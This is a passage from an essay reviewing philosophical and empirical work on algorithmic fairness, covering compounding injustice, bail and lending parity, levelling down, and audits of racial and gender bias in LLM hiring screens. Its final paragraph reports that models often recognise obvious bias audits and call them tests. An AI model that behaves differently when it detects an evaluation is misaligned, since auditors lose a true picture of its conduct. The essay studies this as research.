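2. Someone who treats a victim worse because of the injustice or its direct effects, and so adds to the harm, compounds the injustice.
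3. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
4. Lenders, employers and officials who act on such traits often compound injustice.
5. They therefore often have a moral reason not to act on them, even if their predictions are accurate.

In Hellman's main example, a life insurer charges Amy more because a violent partner has abused her and abused women are more likely to die during the policy, so the abuse also costs her money. In another, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school should have taught her. The employer didn't fund the school, but it does choose its hiring criteria. Hellman allows that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. For instance, a woman is justified in leaving a violent partner even if he became violent because others had abused him. For jobs and loans, the principle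 may help only people who fall slightly short of the requirements.

Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that other concerns explain why these examples are persuasive. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and it is bad to burden such people further whether or not anyone wronged them. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable also seems to accept the abuse. Eidelson supports this second explanation with the case of a wealthy, recent African immigrant whom an employer rejects because of a generalisation about black candidates. The decision seems objectionable in the same way, although it doesn't worsen any injustice she has suffered.

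Eidelson's main objection is to premise 2, which counts the use of an injustice's effects as well as the use of the injustice itself. A prison might grant early release on the basis of a personality test for violence, and one prisoner might fail because abuse in childhood made him violent. The prison would want to know about violence even if child abuse did not exist, and the abuse plays no part in its reasons. Eidelson concludes that the prison owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation.

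Hellman can answer that people who set criteria know the unjust background and share responsibility for deepening its effects, as she says of Aliyah's employer. According to Eidelson, she maintained her position in a published reply and suggested that their intuitions may simply differ. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed amendments to her principle. In an article described in Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, he argues that some of the principle's appeal comes from a different duty.

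Eidelson's objection seems to narrow premise 2 rather than defeat it. If using any effect of an injustice compounds that injustice, then a hospital compounds injustice whenever it requires surgeons to have skills that bad schools failed to teach. Hellman would say that patients' safety outweighs this, but it is odd to think that the hospital has a moral reason against the requirement that needs outweighing. Using the abuse itself against Amy is a stronger case of compounding injustice.

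Eidelson wants to replace the argument with one about "patterned inequality". When a visible group is disproportionately poor, employers expect less of its members, who then have less reason to acquire skills. Segregation concentrates the poverty, and stigma reduces other people's sympathy. Accurate selection keeps the pattern going, which is a reason to depart from accurate selection. This resembles anti-subordination, but Eidelson adds that the case would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. His argument therefore doesn't depend on tracing causes or on anyone's personal complaint. Aliyah should get the job because hiring her would reduce the patterned inequality, and an equally wronged applicant whose group isn't part of such a pattern has no claim of this kind.

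### A lender who did not cause the poverty

Hellman also describes a borrower, Darnell, who has missed out on job interviews because of his black-sounding name and earns less as a result. A lender knows that judging applicants by salary puts many black borrowers at a disadvantage, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But these are still linked to the injustice, because discrimination may have damaged Darnell's credit and health, and low pay may have made him less likely to marry.

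Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $9,000 if he doesn't. The lender can expect a profit only if the chance of repayment is above 90%. If Darnell's chance is 88%, the lender can expect to lose $200 on him (0.88 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $9,000). If it is 80%, the expected loss is $1,000. Hellman's principle might justify accepting the $200 loss, but the $1,000 loss may well outweigh the principle. On Eidelson's view, the lender does Darnell no special wrong by considering his income, since people with little money would be worse credit risks in a just society too. The lender might still have to consider how refusing many such borrowers affects the racial pattern. But Eidelson warns that looser standards can make the pattern worse if enough of the new borrowers default and lose their homes.

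Now suppose another applicant also has an 88% chance of repaying, because an illness that was nobody's fault reduced his income. Hellman is less sure that misfortune creates a duty similar to the one created by injustice, but she doesn't rule it out. A lender that makes an exception only for Darnell has to find out why each applicant is poor, which would be intrusive, or guess from race, which would favour some people who have suffered little discrimination. Hellman thinks a well-founded guess gives the lender a reason to make the exception, though a weaker one when the guess is less certain. Relying on a guess seems acceptable while the lender alone bears the cost, but harder to defend to an applicant who loses a loan because of it.

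Coots and colleagues' audit found that an online platform charged black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. Hellman's principle might also give the platform a reason to keep undercharging black borrowers, but not to keep overcharging women.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test that separates some uses of accurate data from others. They compare two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. The predictive system seems more unfair, even though both systems send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more mistaken stops and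 more police violence.

Loi and colleagues think existing theories don't explain why. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, because segregation and poverty helped cause the crimes on camera too. Loi and colleagues make a similar criticism of a principle Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed in 2023, under which a predictive model is just only if nobody could make it work better for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Lazar and Stone add that a gap in performance matters more when the background injustice is worse. Loi and colleagues reply that both police systems operate in the same unjust society, so the principle can't distinguish them. This shows at most that the principle is incomplete. The principle concerns how well a model works for each group, and a model can work equally well for everyone and still use evidence in an objectionable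 way.

Their own explanation depends on whether the evidence would still be evidence in a just world. To apply the test, an analyst

1. identifies the mechanism that makes evidence E informative about outcome O;
2. checks whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice;
3. if it is, imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether E would still be informative about O.

E passes the test if it would still be informative without the unjust process. Camera footage of a robbery passes because a camera would record a robber in any society. Records of past crime in poor neighbourhoods fail, according to Loi and colleagues, because they predict future crime through segregation, underfunded schools and concentrated poverty. Records of theft at a busy station pass, since crowds attract pickpockets anywhere. The analyst has to imagine the removal of an unjust process rather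 than the same person with another race. This is still speculative, but it avoids the objection of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann.

If evidence fails the test, that is a reason for caution about using it to impose a burden, but a reason in favour of using it to provide help. In a medical example from Loi and colleagues, diabetes makes a scarce drug less effective. This link passes because it is biological, even if poverty caused the diabetes. In another, patients without stable housing do worse because they can't store the drug or attend appointments. This link fails, so a clinic should help them with storage and transport rather than deny them the drug.

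The test's result can depend on how the analyst describes the evidence. In a just world, knowing that a district is poor and segregated would do little to help the police predict crime, but knowing that a street had many burglaries last month might still help a lot. Loi and colleagues accept short-term predictions from repeated break-ins. Crime records mix the two kinds of information, so an analyst would have to separate them before applying the test. It is also hard to tell help from burden in competitive decisions, because a score that gives one applicant a place in the training scheme denies it to another.

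Loi and colleagues think postcodes would fail the test when used by lenders, because they predict creditworthiness through racial differences in access to wealth. Income would presumably pass, for the reason Eidelson's view suggests. The test therefore gives a lender reason to drop Darnell's postcode but not his salary, which may be low enough to get him refused. It identifies suspect evidence, but it doesn't undo the effects of discrimination reflected in the inputs it allows.

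### Individual and group fairness

Computer scientists often describe a conflict between individual fairness, the principle of Dwork and colleagues, and group fairness, which covers measures such as statistical parity. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict is only apparent, because each kind of measure can fit either view of what caused a gap. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices can compare applicants by their raw test scores, which is an individual measure, or require calibration, which is a group measure. A college that attributes it to unjust structures can require statistical parity, a group measure, or keep an individual measure and adjust the scores. For example, if it decides that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average, it can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to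 a 1600 from an applicant outside it.

Binns is right that a measure's name doesn't reveal the values behind it. A rejected applicant who complains that someone with a lower score was chosen over him is assuming that raw scores are the right comparison.

But people who agree about the causes can still face a conflict. If bad schools explain half the gap in the training scheme, adjusting for them gives group B about 51 of the 120 places, while parity gives it 60. Parity also lets the managers choose B's trainees badly, which an individual measure would forbid. Binns describes choice and unjust structure as two ends of a spectrum, and most real gaps probably lie between them.

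Binns's lending example also combines two problems that need different treatment. A bank finds that women have worse repayment records, partly because its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Binns would let the bank adjust for both. Adjusting for the clerks' leniency makes the predictions more accurate, but adjusting for single parents' expenses makes them less accurate, so somebody has to bear the cost of more defaults. A man who loses a loan as a result could agree with the bank about unjust structures and still ask why he should lose out because of them. Binns calls the question of how far decision-makers should answer for such inequalities contentious and leaves it open.

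### Who has to put it right

A firm should answer for its own measurements. It chose to use the clerks' records or the managers' ratings, and it can investigate and correct them without a theory of historical justice. It should also answer for wrongs it committed. Hellman mentions that predatory lending may have damaged Darnell's credit. If the same bank made those loans, it owes him compensation.

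It is harder to say what a firm owes for harm done by others. One argument is that people who benefit from an injustice should give up the benefit, even if they are innocent. Lippert-Rasmussen disputes this in an article summarised in Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*. He argues that the four best explanations of such a duty also imply that victims must not refuse the compensation, which nobody believes. Even if this duty exists, it would not apply to a lender that has only lost money on borrowers whom discrimination made poorer, because that lender has no benefit to return.

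The state is usually better placed to act. In many of the cases above it ran the unequal schools or permitted the segregation, and it can spread the cost of repair through taxes. It can also protect firms that behave well from competitors that don't. Suppose one customer in 50 is a victim of abuse, and that a year of life insurance costs the insurer $300 for her and $100 for anyone else. An insurer that charges everyone the same must charge $104 to cover its costs. A rival that charges victims more can offer the other 49 customers $100 and leave the first insurer with only the customers who cost $300. Hellman therefore suggests a law that forbids all insurers to charge victims more, which in this example would add $4 to what each other customer pays. She cites a count of 42 American states that had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

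A public body making the decision can less easily say that someone else caused the injustice. A parole board and a school system are different offices of the same state or of closely connected governments. If the training scheme is public and officials underfunded group B's schools, the scheme's managers have a stronger reason than a private employer to correct for that underfunding.

The strong version of the corrective conception, which makes correction a duty, therefore fits the state better than the private firm. Hellman's principle supports more modest steps for the firm, which are to look for predictors that past injustice has affected less and to accept small losses on people who narrowly miss the cut-off. A public guarantee could cover the $200 that the lender expects to lose on Darnell. A supporter of correction will reply that governments often fail to act, and that the victim then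 bears the loss. This is a serious objection, but a firm that steps in also decides who pays. If the lender recovers its $200 by charging other borrowers more, some of them will be poor for the same reasons as Darnell.

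## What correction costs, whether it lasts and whether people accept it

The lender's expected $200 loss on Darnell is an invented figure. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used real records to make an early estimate of the losses that would result if American judges applied several fairness rules when deciding which defendants to jail until trial.

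### Parity in bail decisions

Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Each detention then gains p − c, and the value of a rule is

u(d) = E[d(X) · (p − c)],

where d(X) is 1 for people the rule detains and 0 for the rest, and E is the average over all defendants. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone with p ≥ c, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if the rule must also satisfy statistical parity or equal false-alarm rates, the best choice is a separate cut-off for each group.

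They then used records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County. Their model predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. They required every rule to detain 30% of defendants.

| Rule | Detainees whom a common cut-off would release | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-alarm rates | 14% | 7% |
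| Parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The common cut-off also does harm. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Parity would detain 30% of each group, so judges would jail some white defendants with risks below the common cut-off and release some black defendants with risks above it. Those white defendants would lose their freedom, which is a more serious loss than the place an applicant loses to correction in the training scheme.

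A partial correction may increase violent crime much less than a full one. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose letting the groups' rates of missed cases differ within a small tolerance. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the proof about separate cut-offs to this kind of partial fairness. The first steps towards parity swap people just above the cut-off for people just below it, whose risks are almost the same, while later steps swap people whose risks differ more. If defendants are spread evenly around the cut-off, the increase in violent crime grows with the square of the gap closed. Closing half the gap would then raise violent crime by a little over 2% instead of 9%.

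### Whether lost accuracy is a real cost

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the idea that making criminal justice models fairer harms society. Arrest records can misstate who commits crimes, so a fairer model may be less accurate at predicting arrests without being less accurate at predicting crime.

They first examined the COMPAS scores. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score, and 2.66 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction from an ordinary model trained on those scores. They also estimated that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix don't include prior arrests, so this estimate may be too high.

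They then made the model satisfy statistical parity. Its accuracy, measured as agreement with the COMPAS ratings, fell from 76% to 53% for black defendants and from 82% to 78% for others. For 1,244 people they could also check who was arrested again within two years. The totals below combine their figures for black defendants and everyone else. Each fairness rule has its own ordinary model for comparison.

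| Model | Rated high-risk | Rearrested but rated low-risk | Not rearrested but rated high-risk | Correct about rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first comparison | 300 | 231 | 90 | 74.2% |
| Statistical parity | 23 | 421 | 3 | 65.9% |
| Ordinary, second comparison | 431 | 151 | 141 | 76.5% |
| Equalised odds | 219 | 261 | 39 | 75.9% |

The parity model brings the groups together by rating 98% of people low-risk. A court that followed it would release almost everyone, and no model is needed for that. The equalised-odds model loses almost no accuracy but flags only half as many people. It flags 102 fewer people who were not rearrested and 110 fewer who were. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many needless detentions a court would accept to prevent one offence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed, so their rules could not avoid false alarms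 by detaining fewer people. The two papers' figures therefore don't measure the same thing.

The argument about arrests is a more direct challenge to the earlier estimate. In simple terms,

recorded risk = true risk × chance that an offence leads to arrest.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which judges detain black defendants whose recorded risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose recorded risk is at least 10%. If an offence by a black defendant were twice as likely to lead to arrest as one by a white defendant, both cut-offs would represent the same true risk. The separate cut-offs would then correct an error rather than give a preference, as with the faulty score in the training scheme.

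So the dispute depends largely on how biased arrests are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a black person as a white person for an offence. They also report that black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted only violent crime, and they cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for it matches what victims report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai doubt this, partly because black people's share of arrests for violent crime is higher than their share of convictions.

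Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little, and they don't estimate how much violent crime their models would allow. They give good reason not to treat lost accuracy as a harm to society, especially when a score predicts arrest for any offence, including drug possession. The 2017 estimate for violent crime is still the better guide to that particular harm, though it could be too high if arrests for violent crime are more biased than the victim reports suggest.

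### Levelling down

Some corrections do harm without benefiting anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often level down in this way. Their example is a model that misses more future lung cancers among black patients than among white ones.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups will develop cancer. The clinic can find more of group B's cancers by lowering the cut-off for that group, but if it tried to find more than 70, it would have more false alarms than it could follow up.

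| Rule | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 |
| Lower cut-off for B | 80 | 70 |
| Equal detection rates | 70 | 70 |

The second rule finds ten more cancers in B. The third reaches parity by missing ten more in A, which helps nobody in B.

A program can produce such a result without anyone intending it. When it has to equalise detection rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, it changes the least certain predictions in both groups, from negative to positive for some people in B and from positive to negative for some in A. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the better-off group's rates fell in both. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides this drop, though they could easily publish each group's rate as well.

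Taking a place in the training scheme from someone in group A is different, because someone in group B gets it. The objection to levelling down therefore doesn't apply to every correction that makes somebody worse off. It applies best to goods that one person can have without taking them from another, such as an accurate diagnosis.

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to them. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everybody alike when it closed its public swimming pools, but it did so to avoid integrating them. A developer might similarly withhold a model that works badly for one group until it improves, but a clinic that lets cancers go undetected to make two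 percentages match is not working towards any such improvement.

The proposed remedy is to set a minimum rate for each group instead of an equal rate. With a minimum of 70 in the example, the clinic would choose the second rule, because worsening A's results would not help meet the target. Meeting a minimum can require more false alarms than ordinary parity does, and so more spending on follow-up scans.

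Prioritarianism also favours the second rule, because the ten extra cancers found in A still count, though less than those found in B. Baumann and colleagues discuss maximin, which judges a rule by the result for the worst-off group. It ranks the last two rules equally, since B gets 70 either way, so preferring the second would require a tie-break in favour of helping A. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a guarantee that no group is worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. That excludes levelling down, but here it would require 80 in both groups, which the clinic can't achieve. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several methods that consider only options in which one group can't gain unless another loses. Judged by cancers found, all of them would reject the third rule.

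### Preferences and stereotypes

Supporters of preferences often expect them to be temporary. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury built an economic model in which preferences may or may not become unnecessary. Two groups of workers have equal ability and face the same training costs. Employers can't see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and their beliefs about each group. Those beliefs can be self-fulfilling because they affect the reward for training, and therefore how many people train.

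Suppose half of trained workers clearly pass a test and the rest get an unclear result, while three-quarters of untrained workers clearly fail and the rest get an unclear result. An employer promotes someone with an unclear result only if that person is more likely than not to have trained. In group A, 80% of workers train, so 89% of those with unclear results are trained, and the employer promotes them. In group B, only 20% train, so only 33% of those with unclear results are trained, and the employer doesn't promote them. Training therefore does less for workers in B, which is why fewer of them train.

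Suppose a law requires equal promotion rates. Group B is a tenth of the workforce, so the employer finds it cheaper to promote more people from B than to promote fewer from A. The law can lead to either outcome in the last two rows.

| | Chance of promotion if untrained | Chance if trained | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Group B before the law | 0% | 50% | 20% |
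| Group B if the stereotype disappears | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Group B if the stereotype persists | 83% | 100% | 10% |

In the third row, the employer treats both groups alike and the law is no longer needed. In the fourth, the law makes the employer promote many people from B who clearly failed the test. Training then raises a B worker's chance of promotion by only 17 percentage points, so just a tenth of them train, and the employer still believes, correctly, that most workers in B are untrained. Coate and Loury call this patronising. If officials repealed the law, promotions in B would fall sharply.

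The starting point makes the bad outcome more likely in this example. Only a fifth of B have trained when the law takes effect, so the employer immediately has to promote people who failed, and the reward for training drops. A rule about standards would work better. If the employer had to judge unclear results without knowing anyone's group, it would promote everyone with an unclear result, because 85% of them would be trained. Workers in B would then have the same reason to train as workers in A.

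This is a good argument for equal treatment when stereotypes are the only problem. But it depends on training being equally hard and expensive for both groups. If group B's schools are bad, more of its members will find training too hard or expensive even when the reward is equal. Paying for their training would address that without reducing the reward for doing it. The model also assumes that the quota is strict and that employers learn nothing new about how to judge applicants.

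Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American workplaces that came under federal affirmative-action rules because they held government contracts. The black share of their employees rose, and kept rising after the rules no longer applied. Miller attributes the continued rise to employers having invested in better ways to find and screen applicants. So a temporary rule can have lasting effects, although these rules were looser than the quota in the model, and a rising share doesn't by itself show that employers' beliefs changed.

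### Loans that harm the borrower

A fairness rule can also hurt the people it selects. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a mortgage model that, after correction, approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722, and 157,679 others instead of 148,611. Approvals rose for both groups, so the correction did not level down by reducing one group's approvals. But the model was trained on past approvals, not repayments, and whether the extra loans helped the borrowers depends on how many could repay.

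Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. With a repayment chance of p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

Suppose the applicants have the same chances of repaying as the training scheme's applicants had of succeeding. A lender that accepts only high scorers lends to 80 people in A and 40 in B. B's borrowers gain 30 points each on average, which raises the average score of all 200 people in B by 6 points. Under parity at A's rate, the lender must also lend to 40 medium scorers in B, who lose 37.5 points each on average. Group B's average score then falls by 1.5 points overall, so the group is worse off than it would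 be with no lending, even though the rule was meant to help it.

This result depends on the assumptions. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 50 points, the medium scorers would gain from their loans and parity would help B more than the common cut-off did. Parity would also help B if the scores were wrong and its medium scorers really had a 0.8 chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules do better when the data understate a group's chances of repaying. They proved that both statistical parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them.

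A lender that only wants profit does no such harm in their model, because they assume it refuses anyone whose score a loan would lower on average. But it may also refuse people whom a loan would help. Darnell's lender requires a 90% chance of repayment. His chance is 88%, so he is refused, although a loan would raise his score by 48 points on average. A small correction would therefore benefit him, though a large one could harm people further down the list.

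The model covers only one round of lending and measures outcomes only by credit scores. One borrower might accept a lower score in return for a car that gets her to work, and another might lose her home if she defaults. Designers who use parity to improve people's lives would need to track what happens to the people they select, and reduce the correction if they do badly.

### What people think is fair

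Participants in Saxena and colleagues' loan experiment favoured dividing the money in proportion to repayment rates. This matches what computer scientists call calibrated fairness, under which people receive benefits in proportion to merit. But a job is harder to divide than money, so the nearest equivalent in hiring would be a lottery weighted by merit. People who like the proportional division of money might not want employers to hire that way.

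Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers (2021) tested support for blindness more directly in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. They asked members of the public, computer scientists and lawyers whether an algorithm that estimates defendants' risk before trial should use race or sex. Most people disliked the idea, but support was substantially higher among participants randomly chosen to first read a short passage explaining that leaving these attributes out could lead courts to detain more black or female defendants. The difference was similar in all three groups. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people favour blindness because they think it protects disadvantaged groups, rather than because they hold it as an absolute principle.

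The passage described only one kind of case. In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, using race would have raised black borrowers' interest rates, and reading about that instead might have strengthened people's support for blindness. The experiment also concerned only predictive use.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments in which about 1,200 people judged algorithms for hiring and criminal justice. The algorithms ignored group membership, favoured the privileged group, or favoured the historically marginalised group as a corrective. People of all political views approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured the privileged group. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated the corrective algorithms about as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives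 and white people rated them about as badly as the discriminatory ones. Participants were divided partly because they disagreed about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

That disagreement is partly factual, so surveys can help to show which evidence might change people's minds. They are a poor test of fairness itself, because majorities have supported unjust rules and people's answers may reflect what their own group stands to gain. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, as the polls on affirmative action and race in college admissions showed. Still, a judgement deserves some weight if people keep it after learning new information and it doesn't depend on who benefits, much as philosophers give weight to considered intuitions. Near-universal approval of neutral algorithms is some evidence of this sort for equal treatment, though support for blindness fell among participants in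 Nyarko's experiment when they learned about its possible effects.

Public opinion also affects whether a correction has time to work. In Coate and Loury's model, a preferential policy succeeds only if enough workers come to expect that training will benefit them. Workers who think voters will soon repeal the policy have less reason to train.

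## Language models: identical treatment or recognition of differences

The lending, bail and admissions models described so far each learned one kind of decision from a table of records. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can make similar decisions for an employer without being given any of the employer's records. The employer pastes in a job advert and a résumé and asks whether to interview the applicant.

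A résumé may reveal an applicant's race or sex through her name, her clubs, her languages or a story about her childhood, so an employer can't hide this information from a language model by deleting a column. The employer also hasn't chosen how the model responds to these details. Its responses depend on the text it first learned from and on later training in which developers reward some answers over others. The model can therefore favour a group even if nobody explicitly added points for its members.

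### Telling a model to ignore gender

An employer might instead instruct the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.14 points, and chance could explain the drop.

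Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole gap. This result was almost inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Real résumés contain other clues, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages biased the results even without names. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Hiding names doesn't equalise results between groups either. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details masked. They set the cut-off for selection at each model's median score. The lowest selection rate for any racial group was between 64% and 81% of the highest, depending on the model. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates,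 69% of white, 66% of black and 59% of Native American ones.

The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report a ratio of 96% for its own product. Someone who believes in equal treatment needn't object to the language models' gaps if the candidates' qualifications differed. It is impossible to tell from the data whether they did, because candidates counted as "successful" if an employer had invited them to an on-site interview, offered them a job or hired them. Like the records at St George's, these labels describe past decisions rather than how well anyone did the job.

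### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Tests with invented candidates avoid this problem because the researcher controls the qualifications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of invented candidates for each. Each pair shared the same education, work history, age and gender, but one candidate had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models was given one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

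Only pairs with different answers contribute to the racial gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, output a yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters found a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms.

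Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no statistically significant gap. The table shows some of these models.

| Model | Release | Gap in favour of white names (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (no clear gap) | 11.7% |
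| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Strictly defined, equal treatment requires the same answer to both files in every pair, where only the name differs, and not just equal results on average. GPT-oss-120b looks fair on average, but its answers differed in more than one pair in nine. Gemma 4 clearly tilts towards black names, but its answers differed in only one pair in 44. Some of these differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. Others may be noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently even at settings meant to prevent this. Sending each file twice, unchanged, would show how much is noise.

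Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to favour either group, because a screener that does so "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Someone who holds the corrective conception might welcome a preference for black names because it offsets prejudice elsewhere. If about 35% of employers used Llama 3.1 8B and the rest had recruiters like those in the field experiment, the two gaps would roughly cancel out (0.35 × 3.01 ≈ 0.65 × 1.6). But the model may not help the same applicants whom prejudiced recruiters reject.

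The tilt also doesn't meet the requirements of the corrective conception, because nobody identified an injustice, chose the size of the preference to match it or decided when it should end. A firm that switched from Llama 3.1 8B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had no clear racial gap, would drop the preference without knowing it had ever had one. In this respect the tilt resembles the cheap loans that black borrowers got from the platform in Coots and colleagues' audit.

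The tilt might also improve predictions if a black applicant's record understates her ability, as the lukewarm reference does in Eidelson's example. Gao and colleagues' audit can't test this because its applicants are fictional and have no job performance to compare with the predictions.

### Where the tilt comes from

Gao and colleagues hypothesise that later training first pushed models past neutrality, so that they favoured minority names, and then back towards it as developers' methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and black names by 0.61 in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, favours black names by the second-largest margin, and a single model is weak evidence of what all models were like in 2023.

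Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a separate program that rates answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, found that this standard method improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender.

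The experiment's reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. A uniform bonus like this has no effect on training, because the method compares only answers to the same prompt. The harm comes when the reward model gives higher scores to different kinds of answers for different groups, such as a warm tone for one and a direct list for another. The language model then learns to answer the two groups differently. Later training can therefore create group differences, though this experiment doesn't show that such training caused the tilts in hiring.

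### Gender and the contrary audits

The gender results of Gao and colleagues follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 other models with gender results, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no clear gap. The Japanese experiment also found a preference for women, which was statistically significant for four of the five models.

Other tests have produced different results. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank a man's résumé against a woman's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually put the woman first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually put the man first. Sonnet's average rank was 1.11 for men and 1.89 for women, where 1 is first and 2 is second. But the two résumés in each comparison came from different real people, so one may have been better.

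The advert's wording can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download. Adverts in "agentic" language, the vocabulary of assertiveness and competition, lowered women's scores, and "communal" language partly reversed this. Language that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group. An average over thousands of adverts, like Gao and colleagues' figure, could therefore hide some that disadvantage women.

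In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the most sceptical audit, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. In hiring, black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the shortlisting rates of black and white candidates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The advantage of appearing first in a list was about as large as any group effect they found, and perhaps larger.

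They also found that models usually identify an obvious audit. Models asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical content rather than caution about race. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates, models said without being asked that it was a test in only 2% of cases.

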